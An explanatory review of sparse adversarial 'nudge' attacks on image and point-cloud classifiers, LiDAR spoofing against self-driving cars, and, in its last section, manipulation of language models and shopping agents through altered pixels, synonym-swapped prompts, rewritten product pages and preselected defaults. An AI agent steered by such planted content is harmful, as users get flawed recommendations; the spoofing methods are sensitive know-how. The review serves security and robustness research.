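The next table gives the percentage of all test images that each model still classified correctly after the attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. "Dense-trained" models were adversarially trained against changes to all pixels, and "sparse-trained" models against changes to at most 120 pixels. The ranges cover several models.

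| Models | Pixels changed | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, nine dense-trained | 20 | 5.8–18.2 | 4.7–13.7 | 3.1–11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, sparse-trained (sAT) | 20 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10, sparse-trained (sTRADES) | 20 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 50 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, four dense-trained | 50 | 6.5–40.3 | 4.2–28.4 | 4.0–26.4 |

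An ImageNet picture in these tests has 50,176 pixels, so 50 pixels are 0.1 per cent of it. Of the four dense-trained ImageNet models, the most resistant was XCiT, a transformer. The other three, all convolutional networks, kept at most 8 per cent accuracy under GRS.

Even these figures overstate the models' robustness, because each attack misses some images on which the other succeeds. GRS fooled the sTRADES model on 100 images that sparse-AutoAttack missed, and sparse-AutoAttack fooled it on 33 that GRS missed. Counting the images on which either attack succeeded lowers the model's accuracy from 58.0 to 56.3 per cent.

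σ-zero does worse here than in its own paper. With 20 pixels, it left the nine dense-trained CIFAR-10 models correct on 19 to 37 per cent of the images. The comparison puts it at a disadvantage, because it minimises the number of colour values while the test counts pixels. On two of the dense-trained ImageNet models, there was no significant difference between it and GRS.

### Dense attacks and patches

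A dense attack avoids the hardest part of the search, which is choosing the pixels to change. In Su and colleagues' comparison, the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel, fooled one network on 91 per cent of the images and another on 94 per cent.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) show why projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps, works less well for sparse changes. They considered a limit on the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, which researchers often use as a smoother stand-in for the number of values changed. Under that limit, the best step changes only the value with the largest gradient instead of every value at once, so an attack needs a new gradient for each value it changes. They sped up the attack by changing a fixed share of the values at each step, choosing those with the largest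 gradients.

A patch is a perturbation that changes a block of adjacent pixels, usually a square or disc, to any colours the attacker chooses. A 5 × 5 patch fits into a CIFAR-10 image in 784 positions, while there are about 9 × 10⁴⁹ ways to choose 25 separate pixels. The patch is therefore much easier to place, but it can't do more damage than the best choice of 25 pixels from anywhere in the image, because the possible choices include every patch. In practice, a patch has the advantage that an attacker can print it as a sticker. Whether a patch counts as a nudge depends on its size. A 50 × 50 patch covers 5 per cent of an ImageNet picture, a smaller share than 150 points make up of a 1,024-point cloud.

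### Whether training against dense changes helps

Most adversarial training uses dense changes, and the resulting models may not resist sparse ones. Tramèr and Boneh prove that in one simple task no model can resist both. In this task, each input has one strong element, which equals the correct label (+1 or −1) most of the time, and many weak elements, which are only slightly correlated with it.

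For example, suppose there are 10,000 weak elements, each with an average of 0.02 in the label's direction and random variation of size 1. A model that averages them is right about 98 per cent of the time, but an attacker can defeat it by shifting every element by 0.04. A model that uses only the strong element fails when the attacker changes that element from +1 to −1. Each model resists the attack that defeats the other, like the two linear models compared earlier. Tramèr and Boneh show that every possible model has an average error rate of at least 50 per cent across the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

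Tramèr and Boneh found a similar conflict with real images, using the CIFAR-10 dataset. A model trained against dense changes of up to 4/255 per value kept 71.0 per cent accuracy against them. Its accuracy fell to about 19 per cent against changes with an L1 norm of up to 7.84, which is enough to move seven values across their full range. An ordinary model scored zero against both attacks, so the dense training still gave some protection against L1 changes. Training against L1 changes carried over better, giving 66 per cent accuracy against those changes and 53 per cent against dense ones.

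*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) suggests that such accuracies might fall further if the attacks restarted from several random positions. Tramèr and Boneh do report using 20 restarts for their gradient attacks on CIFAR-10.

In experiments on handwritten digits, training against dense attacks made a model look robust to sparse attacks when it wasn't. Most pixels in these images are black, with a value of 0. The model was trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and learned to ignore values below about 0.3, which blocks dense attacks. A sparse attacker can still exceed this threshold by raising a few pixels from 0 to 1. Because the model ignores small increases from 0, gradient-based attacks had no gradient to follow and failed, but attacks that don't use gradients succeeded.

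The 2026 comparison is a more direct test because it counts pixels instead of using the L1 norm. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of four CIFAR-10 networks of similar size after sparse-AutoAttack. One of the two dense-trained models was trained with a limit on the largest change (L∞), and the other with a limit on the overall length of the perturbation (L2).

| Pixels changed | Ordinary | Dense-trained, L∞ | Dense-trained, L2 | Sparse-trained (sAT) |
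|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7 | 44.3 | 59.7 | 72.9 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 31.3 | 59.2 |
| 20 | not tested | 6.3 | 4.7 | 35.2 |
| 30 | not tested | 0.7 | 0.0 | 19.5 |

Dense training therefore makes a sparse attack harder but doesn't stop it. An attacker has to change about 20 pixels to have the same effect on the dense-trained models that five pixels have on the ordinary one. Other differences between the training recipes, such as the data they use, may account for part of this gap.

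*Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that attacks on adversarially trained models usually altered more values than attacks on ordinary ones, which the paper takes as a sign of added robustness to sparse changes. This is weaker evidence than a search for the fewest changes would give, because the attacks only limited L1 or a similar norm.

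Training directly against sparse changes works better, but it is difficult. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) found that computing each training attack in a single step, to save time, fails because the step often changes the wrong pixels. They also found that the loss changes more abruptly under a pixel limit than under L1, L2 or L∞ limits, and they partly solved the problem by smoothing the loss.

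### From pixels to points

The image results support two conclusions about point clouds. In both settings, changing a few elements out of about a thousand is enough to fool an ordinary network, and a poor search makes a model look much safer than it is. The 2026 findings suggest that Zhao and colleagues' gradient version did so badly with a single point partly because it accepts every step, not only because it chooses the point early. GRS lost much of its strength when it accepted every swap. A natural improvement would be a version for point clouds that checks each move against the real margin and can exchange one point for another.

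Other results do not carry over, because a pixel has a fixed position and a limited range of values. Each of its three colour values can change by at most 1, so the error of the linear estimate is at most 1.5 H, where H is again the limit on how fast the gradient changes. In Tan and Kotthaus's attack on PointNet++, a point moves about 16 units, which raises the maximum error to about 128 H, so the gradient at the starting position may be almost useless for predicting the effect of the move.

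The limited range also gives an image attacker a short list of extreme colours to try. There is no such list for a point unless the system rejects coordinates outside a fixed box. The image results suggest that this simple restriction would help but would not be enough. When Tan and Kotthaus kept a single altered pixel within its normal range, their attack on a digit classifier almost always failed, but changing ten pixels within their normal range is enough to defeat an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on nearly every image.

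## What an attacker needs outside the laboratory

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers edited the numbers in a file and gave the file directly to a model. An attacker who wants to fool a car on a road has to change what its sensors measure, usually without knowing which model will process the measurements. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that nudge attacks are "within the range of operational feasibility", and give LiDAR-based driving systems as their example. That conclusion depends on five premises:

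1. The attacker knows enough about the model to choose which elements to alter.
2. The attacker can alter those elements in the way the attack requires.
3. The alteration survives the rest of the system, including any comparison with earlier scans or other sensors.
4. The changed answer leads to harm.
5. No cruder attack would do the same harm at a lower cost.

The attack fails if any of the first four is false. If only the fifth is false, the attack works but few people have a reason to use it.

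### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues describes attackers in four respects.

- **Stage.** An attacker can interfere during training or after deployment. A nudge attack takes place after deployment.
- **Goal.** An attacker may want to stop others from using the system (availability), make it give wrong outputs (integrity) or extract confidential information (privacy). A nudge attack violates integrity, although the practical effect may be a loss of availability, for example if a wrong output makes a driverless taxi stop in the road.
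- **Capability.** A nudge attacker needs control over the inputs that the deployed model receives, and in some versions also the ability to query it. The other capabilities in the taxonomy concern the training data, its labels, the model's parameters and the source code.
- **Knowledge.** The attacker may know everything about the system, nothing, or something in between.

Researchers don't agree on the terms for what an attacker knows. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found that some papers assume a white-box attacker knows the training data, while others assume the attacker doesn't. Zhao and colleagues also use different terms from those in the NIST taxonomy.

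| What the attacker has | Zhao and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | White-box | White-box |
| The class probabilities it returns | Grey-box | Black-box, score-based |
| Only the label it returns | Not tested | Black-box, decision-based |
| Another model trained on the same data | Blind black-box | Grey-box |

The last row matters most. Vassilev and colleagues count access to data similar to the training data as a typical grey-box assumption. Zhao and colleagues trained all the networks in their blind test on the same collection of shapes, so their "blind" attacker knew a good deal about the target's training data.

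### Knowledge of the model

An attacker can get the parameters if the developer publishes them, as some open-source driving projects do. Commercial operators generally keep theirs secret. Vassilev and colleagues describe the white-box setting as a very strong assumption, which researchers make mainly to test systems against the worst case.

The query-based attack requires less knowledge but takes about 1,100 queries per shape. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000, so 1,100 is an ordinary number for an online service that anyone can query. But an attacker at the roadside can't see the class probabilities that a passing car computes. The attacker would have to obtain the same software and run it privately, and could then often read the parameters as well.

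Online services can also be hard to query. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks that need many attempts, and few messages reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The verdict combines results from several layers and arrives after a delay, so a spammer may not learn which message caused it, or even that a model was involved.

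The number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 competition, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector they could query but not inspect. The winning team used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

An attacker who can neither read the parameters nor query the model must rely on transfer. To test this, Zhao and colleagues made adversarial point clouds on a PointNet trained on ModelNet40, then gave them to DGCNN and to a second PointNet that differed only in its random starting values. For comparison, they list two older attacks by Xiang and colleagues, which add points instead of moving them. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

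| Attack | Points altered or added | Second PointNet | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge | 1 | 19.9 | 33.5 |
| Nudge | 150 | 52.2 | 69.5 |
| Added objects | 192 | 39.2 | 16.5 |
| Added clusters | 768 | 48.3 | 16.9 |

One moved point fooled DGCNN about twice as often as hundreds of added points did, but this result may have little to do with transfer. An attack that exploits something specific to one network should work best on that network. The one-point attack fooled the PointNet it was made for on only 25 per cent of the shapes, a lower rate than on DGCNN. Attacking DGCNN directly, with full knowledge of its parameters, raised the rate by only three percentage points, to 36.5 per cent, which is within sampling error.

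Nudges also transferred better to DGCNN than to a second PointNet, which is unusual because networks of the same design should share more weaknesses. The attacks by Xiang and colleagues transferred much better to a second PointNet than to DGCNN.

DGCNN may simply change its answer often when a point moves that far, whichever point it is. Displacing random points would test this, but Zhao and colleagues did so only on PointNet, where moving one point changed the answer for 12 per cent of the shapes. If the rate on DGCNN were also 12 per cent, the attack would account for nearly two-thirds of the 33.5 per cent, but at 30 per cent general fragility would account for almost all of it.

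Fragility and transfer overlap, since Vassilev and colleagues cite work that identifies the target's own vulnerability as one of the two main factors in transfer. But if any displaced point works, the attacker needs neither a second model nor a search, and the result provides no evidence about choosing elements for their effect.

The evidence of transfer is better for attacks that nudge 150 points. These nudges fooled the second PointNet on 52 per cent of the shapes, while moving 150 random points fooled the first PointNet on 18 per cent. The two networks have the same design and training data, so noise should affect them about equally, and transfer probably explains most of the difference. The attack was still much weaker than on the network it was made for, where it succeeded on 97 per cent of the shapes.

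A company's model would be harder to attack because the company trains it on private recordings, but transfer can work against commercial products. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who got past Proofpoint's email protection by training a substitute model and using what they learned from it against the real one.

### Control over individual points

Zhao and colleagues chose small point budgets with the limits of LiDAR spoofing in mind. A spoofing attacker makes the sensor record returns from surfaces that aren't there. They cite a 2019 study by Cao and colleagues, which estimated that an attacker could create about 100 false points, but only 60 reliably. An attack that changes ten points is within those limits, unlike one that changes 1,003.

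Later LiDAR spoofing devices can inject far more false points than early ones. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for LiDAR detectors under attack, associates 100 to 200 false points with early devices and treats 300 to 1,000 as representative of the best current ones. It gives a maximum of 4,200 for one system, about four times the number of points in a standard test cloud.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) injected a false wall in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h. The wall averaged 248 LiDAR points when it was 50 to 60 metres from the car, and 1,016 at 20 to 30 metres. They list no earlier physical demonstration on a target moving faster than 5 km/h.

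The number of points is therefore no longer the main obstacle on sensors of this kind. Unlike a false wall, a nudge attack also needs each point in a particular place. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that a LiDAR fires its pulses at predetermined angles. A false pulse changes only the measured distance, so it moves a point nearer or further along the line of one pulse. A real spoofer would therefore be able to adjust only one number per point, not the three in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. The published success rates don't account for this limit.

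Many newer sensors make precise placement harder still because they vary the timing of their pulses at random, so the attacker can't predict when the sensor will measure a given direction. Manufacturers introduced this feature to stop sensors on different cars from interfering with one another. Sato and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to synchronise an attack with such a sensor, and their false wall required an older sensor with predictable timing. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, also reports that such features make it harder to inject a chosen pattern.

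Other injection methods may get around some of these limits. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes attacks, tested on five commercial sensors, that use electromagnetic interference instead of light. According to the paper, these attacks can inject five times as many controllable points as the best laser attacks.

The newer sensors are still vulnerable to attacks that erase points, because the attacker doesn't need to control where any single point goes. On two sensors that also try to recognise their own pulses, Sato and colleagues removed at least 96 per cent of the points in a region large enough to hide a pedestrian. With a newer sensor, an attacker may be able to make a pedestrian disappear but unable to put ten points in ten chosen positions. In 2019, attackers seemed able to place only a few dozen points, but the number of points is no longer the binding limit on either generation of sensor.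 On the newer one, the binding limit is control over position, which a nudge attack needs more than a crude attack does.

Physical objects avoid the timing problem because they reflect the sensor's own pulses. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirror-like surfaces to add or remove objects in a car's view. The attacks disrupted object detection in Autoware, an open-source driving system, and triggered hazardous driving, with much of the testing in a simulator. But a mirror alters many points at once, and its angle determines which ones.

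A small reflector placed to shift ten chosen points would work from only one viewpoint, because different pulses would hit it as the car approached. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in computer security. Attackers may calculate which measured features of a malicious app to change, but they still have to write a working app with the changed features.

### What happens to the altered points

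The classifiers in the earlier experiments received a single object with nothing around it. In a car, another program must first find the object in the scene, and it may not treat a distant point as part of the object. Scaled to the length of a 4.5-metre car, the average moves in Tan and Kotthaus's one-point attack would shift the point about 1.9 metres for PointNet and 36 metres for PointNet++. A program that crops the scene to a box around the car would discard the point in the second case and probably in the first.

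Ordinary sensor noise could mask very short moves. The 2025 attack by Tang and colleagues fooled PointNet on every shape with a Hausdorff distance of 0.003, which on the same scale would be less than a centimetre. Automotive LiDARs typically measure distance with an error of a few centimetres. The ten-point version, with a distance of 0.019, or about four centimetres, is closer to what a sensor could register. These figures are rough because the two studies may have scaled their shapes differently.

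Resampling is another obstacle. Many point-cloud networks take a fixed number of points, so a program selects that number from a larger scan. Zhao and colleagues reduced their shapes to 1,024 points before the attack, so the altered points never went through this step. If an object returns 2,048 points and the program keeps a random half, a single altered point has a 50 per cent chance of surviving one scan and about a 3 per cent chance of surviving five in a row.

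If a program randomly keeps half the points in each scan, an average of five out of ten altered points will remain, which may not be enough if the attack depends on all ten. PointNet++ instead repeatedly picks the point furthest from those already selected, so it would almost always keep an outlier.

Cars also combine scans over time. A tracker might use the most common label from the last five scans. The one-point gradient attack on PointNet with ModelNet40 changed the answer 25 per cent of the time. If it did so independently for each scan, at least three of the five labels would be wrong only about 10 per cent of the time. At the 90 per cent rate of the ten-point attack on DGCNN, this would happen 99 per cent of the time.

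Real scans are correlated because consecutive views of an object look alike, so an attack that works once is likely to work again. But an untargeted attack may produce a different wrong label in each scan, and then no wrong label would have a majority.

The detector's memory of earlier scans protects the car at first, but it may help an attacker who can keep up the attack. *ATLAS* distinguishes the start of an attack, when the detector can still draw on clean scans, from the later phase, when false points have entered its memory and errors can accumulate.

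According to a summary on daily.dev, a technology news aggregator, researchers found that some published attacks succeeded every time against one function of a commercial traffic-sign recognition system but did not generalise to others. The summary cites commercial systems' memory of where they have detected signs as a key factor.

Attackers can avoid the problem of persistence by altering the sensor instead of the scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (Li, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) describes a mostly translucent sticker placed on a camera lens. The sticker stays in place in every frame and is designed to work on any view of the target object. It made image classifiers return a wrong label chosen in advance 49.6 per cent of the time, a high rate for a targeted physical attack.

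A sticker on the camera lens solves both the placement and persistence problems, but the attacker has to touch the camera. It is also not a nudge attack, because marks on a lens are out of focus and each one affects many pixels.

A vehicle's other sensors may contradict the altered one. *SoK* (2025), a systematic review of attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces how each attack would spread through the vehicle's software. If an attack makes a LiDAR miss an object, the error reaches the next stage only if the LiDAR data dominates when the software combines data from the sensors. Sato and colleagues believe it often does. They expect cameras and radar to make a system more robust, but far from robust enough, because the most automated vehicles rely heavily on LiDAR.

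Work on localisation, where a car uses LiDAR to work out its own position, shows how much it can matter whether the car has other sensors. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) assumes a victim that relies on LiDAR alone. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) developed a stronger attack that also works in cities and indoors, but they could detect it by comparing the LiDAR's estimate with the car's motion sensors. That check works because motion sensors also measure the car's movement. They can't tell a pedestrian from a post, so a wrong label would have to be checked against a camera or radar.

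### From a wrong label to harm

Many of the errors that count as successes for an untargeted attack would be harmless on a road. A car should brake for a stationary lorry even if it mistakes the lorry for a van or can't identify it. The dangerous errors are more specific, such as missing an object, detecting one that isn't there, or mistaking a pedestrian for a fixed post. The first two are detection errors, which Zhao and colleagues did not test. The third is a targeted error, and targeted attacks succeed less often.

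A missed object doesn't always lead to a crash. According to *SoK*, the attack must also be sustained and take effect close to the target before the planning software makes a mistake that ends in a collision. False objects don't have to last as long. Sato and colleagues note that one visible for only a few scans can cause hard braking.

Researchers have carried out what they describe as the first spoofing attacks on a vehicle controlled by driving software. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped seven metres from an inflatable mock car. When they erased the mock car's points from the sensor data, the vehicle hit it. In another test, the vehicle stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. It was travelling at 5 km/h in the crash test and 15 km/h in the wall test, the highest speeds they could safely test at their site.

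This is strong evidence that LiDAR spoofing can cause harm, but it does little to support the case for nudge attacks. The vehicle detected obstacles with Euclidean clustering, which groups nearby points and uses no trained network. The attack succeeded because the points were missing, not because a model was sensitive to a few of them.

A wrong label leads to harm more directly when the label itself is the decision. For example, if a phishing detector labels a fraudulent page as safe, users can reach the page. In such cases the attacker can also edit the whole input freely, without being hindered by sensor limits or resampling. Nudge attacks are therefore more plausible against filters for files, messages and web pages than against the cars that Zhao and colleagues had in mind.

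### Cheaper alternatives

An attacker who can spoof a LiDAR has simpler options than a nudge. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes an attack that hides obstacles from the car without knowledge of its model or fine control over the false points. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes jamming that turns nearly the whole point cloud into random noise, and reports that existing countermeasures don't prevent serious consequences such as undetected pedestrians.

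Sato and colleagues measured how well removal works on a car moving at 60 km/h. The table shows how often the detector missed a pedestrian, in per cent. One of the two sensors uses pulse fingerprinting, which checks whether a returning pulse is the sensor's own. The miss rates without an attack are 100 minus the detection rates they report.

| Distance to the pedestrian | No fingerprinting, attack | No fingerprinting, no attack | Fingerprinting, attack | Fingerprinting, no attack |
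|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 100 | 6 | 100 | 0 |
| 40–50 m | 100 | 11 | 100 | 30 |
| 30–40 m | 100 | 0 | 87 | 47 |
| 20–30 m | 96 | 0 | 50 | 51 |
| 10–20 m | 85 | 0 | 72 | 50 |

The braking distance at this speed is about 20 metres, not counting the driver's or computer's reaction time. Without fingerprinting, the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was too close to stop. With fingerprinting, the success rates alone make the attack look stronger than it was. It clearly had an effect at distances over 30 metres, but at 20 to 30 metres the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it.

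Sato and colleagues estimate that a removal attack has to erase at least 95 per cent of the pedestrian's points to fool the detector completely. Erasing all of them is still easier than finding the ten that matter, because it doesn't require a model, a search or precise placement. Nudge attacks were attractive in practice mainly because they change so few points, but this matters less now that spoofers can affect hundreds of points at once.

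Apruzzese and colleagues, who include researchers from Meta and the security company Norton, expect attackers to choose the cheapest method that works, as any business would. Researchers who study attacks rarely consider cost. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none included the cost of people's time.

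They also looked for evidence of what attackers do. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, they found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then studied pages that a security company's phishing detector had been unsure about in July 2022. Their presentation gives the number of these pages as about 9,000, while Vassilev and colleagues give it as 4,600. Most were unlike anything in the training data. From the rest, they collected 100 pages that evaded the detector and found that the phishers had used old tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

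Some of these tricks come close to a nudge. A phisher who blurs a company's logo alters a small part of the page, and one who tries several versions and keeps whichever gets through carries out a slow, manual version of the query-based attack. The evidence doesn't show whether the phishers tested versions this way or guessed.

Other documented cases involve much larger changes and required no knowledge of the model. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a service that checks identities by face recognition, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or presented images of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits. In a later case, US prosecutors said a man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

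The absence of known nudge attacks is weaker evidence than it may appear, because an incident database contains only what somebody noticed and reported. A crash after a few false LiDAR points might look like an ordinary software failure. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that attackers never compute gradients, and call for forensic methods that could identify such attacks. Their search dates from 2022. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, repeats the finding but relies on the same group for it, so it adds no evidence for later years.

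An attacker might still prefer a nudge to avoid detection. Sato and colleagues expect that a car could easily recognise the random pattern that a removal attack leaves, and could then slow down. The 2026 paper on jamming, however, finds that the false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones. Both can be true, because a car may be able to detect the jamming without being able to recover the scene. If manufacturers install such alarms, an attack that leaves most of the point cloud unchanged will gain an advantage over removal that it doesn't have today. To use it against a newer sensor, the attacker would still need a way to place the chosen points.

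## Small changes aimed at language models and AI agents

The three conditions for a nudge attack aren't limited to points or pixels, so they could also apply to attacks on language models and AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that acts for a user, for example by clicking buttons in a web shop. The conditions fit an attack that changes a few pixels of a picture the model reads, or a few words of its prompt. They fit choice-architecture nudges, such as a preselected product, only if someone chose the nudge for its effect on the model.

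### Pixels in a picture

A vision-language model takes a picture and text as input and writes an answer. It typically cuts the picture into patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and processes these lists together with the text. It then gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in the answer.

In January 2026, NVIDIA demonstrated a pixel attack on such a model using a picture of a traffic light. This is similar to attacking a classifier. In an invented example, a user asks whether a car should stop or go, and the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.80 and "go" 0.15. For this question, the model is in effect a classifier with a margin of 0.65, and an attacker who knows its parameters can use the same gradient methods against it.

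The main difference is that a classifier answers the same question about every picture, while a user can ask a vision-language model anything. A change that makes the model answer "go" instead of "stop" may fail if the user asks what colour the light is. An attacker can avoid this problem by changing how the model represents the whole picture, as Liu and Cheung did with point clouds, instead of targeting a single answer.

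As with classifiers, such an attack is a nudge only if it changes few pixels. The success rates given earlier for few-pixel attacks come from image classifiers, so they are a poor guide to how many pixels an attacker would have to change in this kind of attack. Against a commercial model, the attacker would also have to rely on queries or transfer.

### Synonyms in a prompt

*LLM Whisperer* (2024) showed that replacing words in a prompt with synonyms could make language models recommend a chosen brand more often. The synonyms don't change what the user is asking for, so they give no better reason to recommend the brand.

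An attacker can't move a word a short distance along a gradient, because there is no word halfway between "best" and "top". But the list of possible replacements is short. Suppose a prompt has ten replaceable words with five synonyms each. There are 50 ways to replace one word and 1,125 ways to replace two. Trying all 1,175 takes one query each, about as many queries as Zhao and colleagues' query-based attack needs for one shape. Trying every combination of replacements across all ten words would take about 60 million queries.

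A synonym attack can also succeed without crossing a decision boundary. Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so any rise in a brand's probability produces more recommendations. If the new wording raises the brand's chance from 10 to 25 per cent, 15 more users in every hundred see it recommended, and none of them could detect the change from their own answer.

If the attacker picks the synonyms by testing them, the attack meets all three conditions. But the attacker must be able to change what the user types, for example by publishing prompts for people to copy.

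Sellers can influence shopping agents more easily, because the agents read their product pages. Rewriting web content so that AI systems show it more often is called generative engine optimization. *SafeGEO*, a test suite with 600 recommendation cases, applies 22 attacks of this kind to the pages of flawed products. The attacks increased the rate at which agents recommended these products by up to 83.2 per cent. Defensive instructions in the agent's prompt and structured checks of the evidence both reduced the effect.

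These are clear errors, since the products were flawed. But rewriting a page can replace most of its words and add new claims, so many such attacks probably change too much to count as nudges.

### A game with hidden prizes

The first careful tests of choice-architecture nudges on agents reused an experiment designed for people, which Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths published in 2023. The player picks one of several baskets, each holding between 0 and 10 of each kind of prize. The player sees what each kind of prize is worth but not how many of each kind a basket holds, and usually loses 2 points for each of these numbers they uncover.

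If prize A is worth 19 points and prize B 11, a basket with eight As and three Bs is worth 8 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 185 points. The prize values always add up to 30. A player who picks at random earns 150 points on average, and the best possible strategy earns about 184.

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, turned the game into a text table and gave it to eight language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all of them now old. The models uncovered numbers and chose baskets by calling functions. Some played badly even without a nudge. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose without uncovering anything, and GPT-4o Mini often paid to uncover whole rows or columns.

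In the default test, the game offered one basket before play began, and the player could accept or decline it. The offer was always the basket with the most prizes in total. People chose this basket 51 per cent of the time when the game did not offer it and 88 per cent when it did. The table gives the estimates for people and seven of the models.

| Player | Chose the basket when offered | Points without the offer | Points with the offer |
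|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 160.9 | 174.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99% | 146.5 | 179.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 162.7 | 179.5 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 158.9 | 179.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 148.3 | 179.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% | 151.1 | 177.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89–91% | 159.6 | 175.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89–91% | 163.0 | 178.3 |

Five of these models followed the default more often than people did, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it about as often as people did. All seven earned more with the offer than without it.

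In a second test, the game recommended one of six baskets and revealed its highest number, with a message such as "Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!" Picking at random would select the recommended basket 17 per cent of the time. When the message came at the start, people chose that basket 37 per cent of the time and the models between 62 and 99 per cent. When it came after the player had chosen, people switched to the new basket 34 per cent of the time. Most models switched more often, but Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only 13 per cent of the time and o3-mini 15 per cent.

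A third test lowered the cost of uncovering numbers for one prize from 3 points to 1. A lower price changes the incentives, so this is not strictly a choice-architecture nudge. The share of people who began with that prize rose from 58 to 81 per cent. Three models began with it more often than people did, but most of the others did so less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro was highest at 98 per cent. "Hypersensitive" therefore fits the results for defaults and early suggestions better than it fits these.

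Nudges also helped some of the agents. In a final test, the game uncovered six numbers for free, three chosen at random and three that a mathematical model of human choice predicted would help people most. People earned 174 points with this help, compared with 163 when all six numbers were random. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 176 and o3-mini 180.

Cherep and colleagues tried two simple remedies. They asked the models to reason step by step and added records of games played by people to the prompt. Both changed how the models played, and the human examples made some of them uncover numbers more like people do, but neither removed the models' sensitivity to nudges.

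Cherep and colleagues (2026) studied the same four kinds of nudge in the journal article *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* and reached the same conclusion about both remedies. Newer models trained to reason sometimes responded to nudges only about as strongly as people do, but they did so inconsistently and took a lot of extra computation. They also found that nudges moved the models towards worse payoffs as well as better ones.

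### A preselected product in a web shop

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested newer models in a more realistic setting. Their agents used a web browser to buy groceries from a simulated shop copied from an earlier experiment on people. The shop offered two products in each of six categories, such as tomatoes and pasta. The researchers prompted the agent to buy ingredients for a meal with friends and select its preferred product in each category.

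One group of agents saw the products without a nudge. A second group found the target product in each category already selected. A third saw a label saying that the target product had the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Half of the agents in each group had one set of products as targets, and half had the other. Any general preference for a product cancels out, so without a nudge the agents should choose the target product about half the time.

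The experiment used 3,600 agents and six models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each company. Half of the agents ran with reasoning off and half with it set to high, which makes the model write out intermediate steps before it acts. The next table shows how often the agents chose the target product.

| Condition | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
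| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Customer satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

Both nudges worked on all six models, and more strongly than on the people in the original experiment. Reasoning weakened the default's effect but slightly strengthened the label's.

Halimeh and colleagues explain the difference with dual-process theory, which distinguishes people's fast, automatic thinking from their slow, reflective thinking. A default works on people because keeping it takes no thought, whereas information about other customers works only if they take it into account. The researchers treat the reasoning setting as a stand-in for the two kinds of thinking, but don't claim that a language model has either.

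The same explanation can be given without psychology. A preselected product comes with no argument in its favour, and an agent can keep it by doing nothing. If the agent first writes out a comparison of the two products, the comparison may favour the other one. But the satisfaction label is an argument the agent can include in its comparison, so more reasoning gives the label more chances to affect the choice. The researchers also suspect that training on human feedback makes models more likely to go along with other people's views. The experiment measured choices and did not test either mechanism directly.

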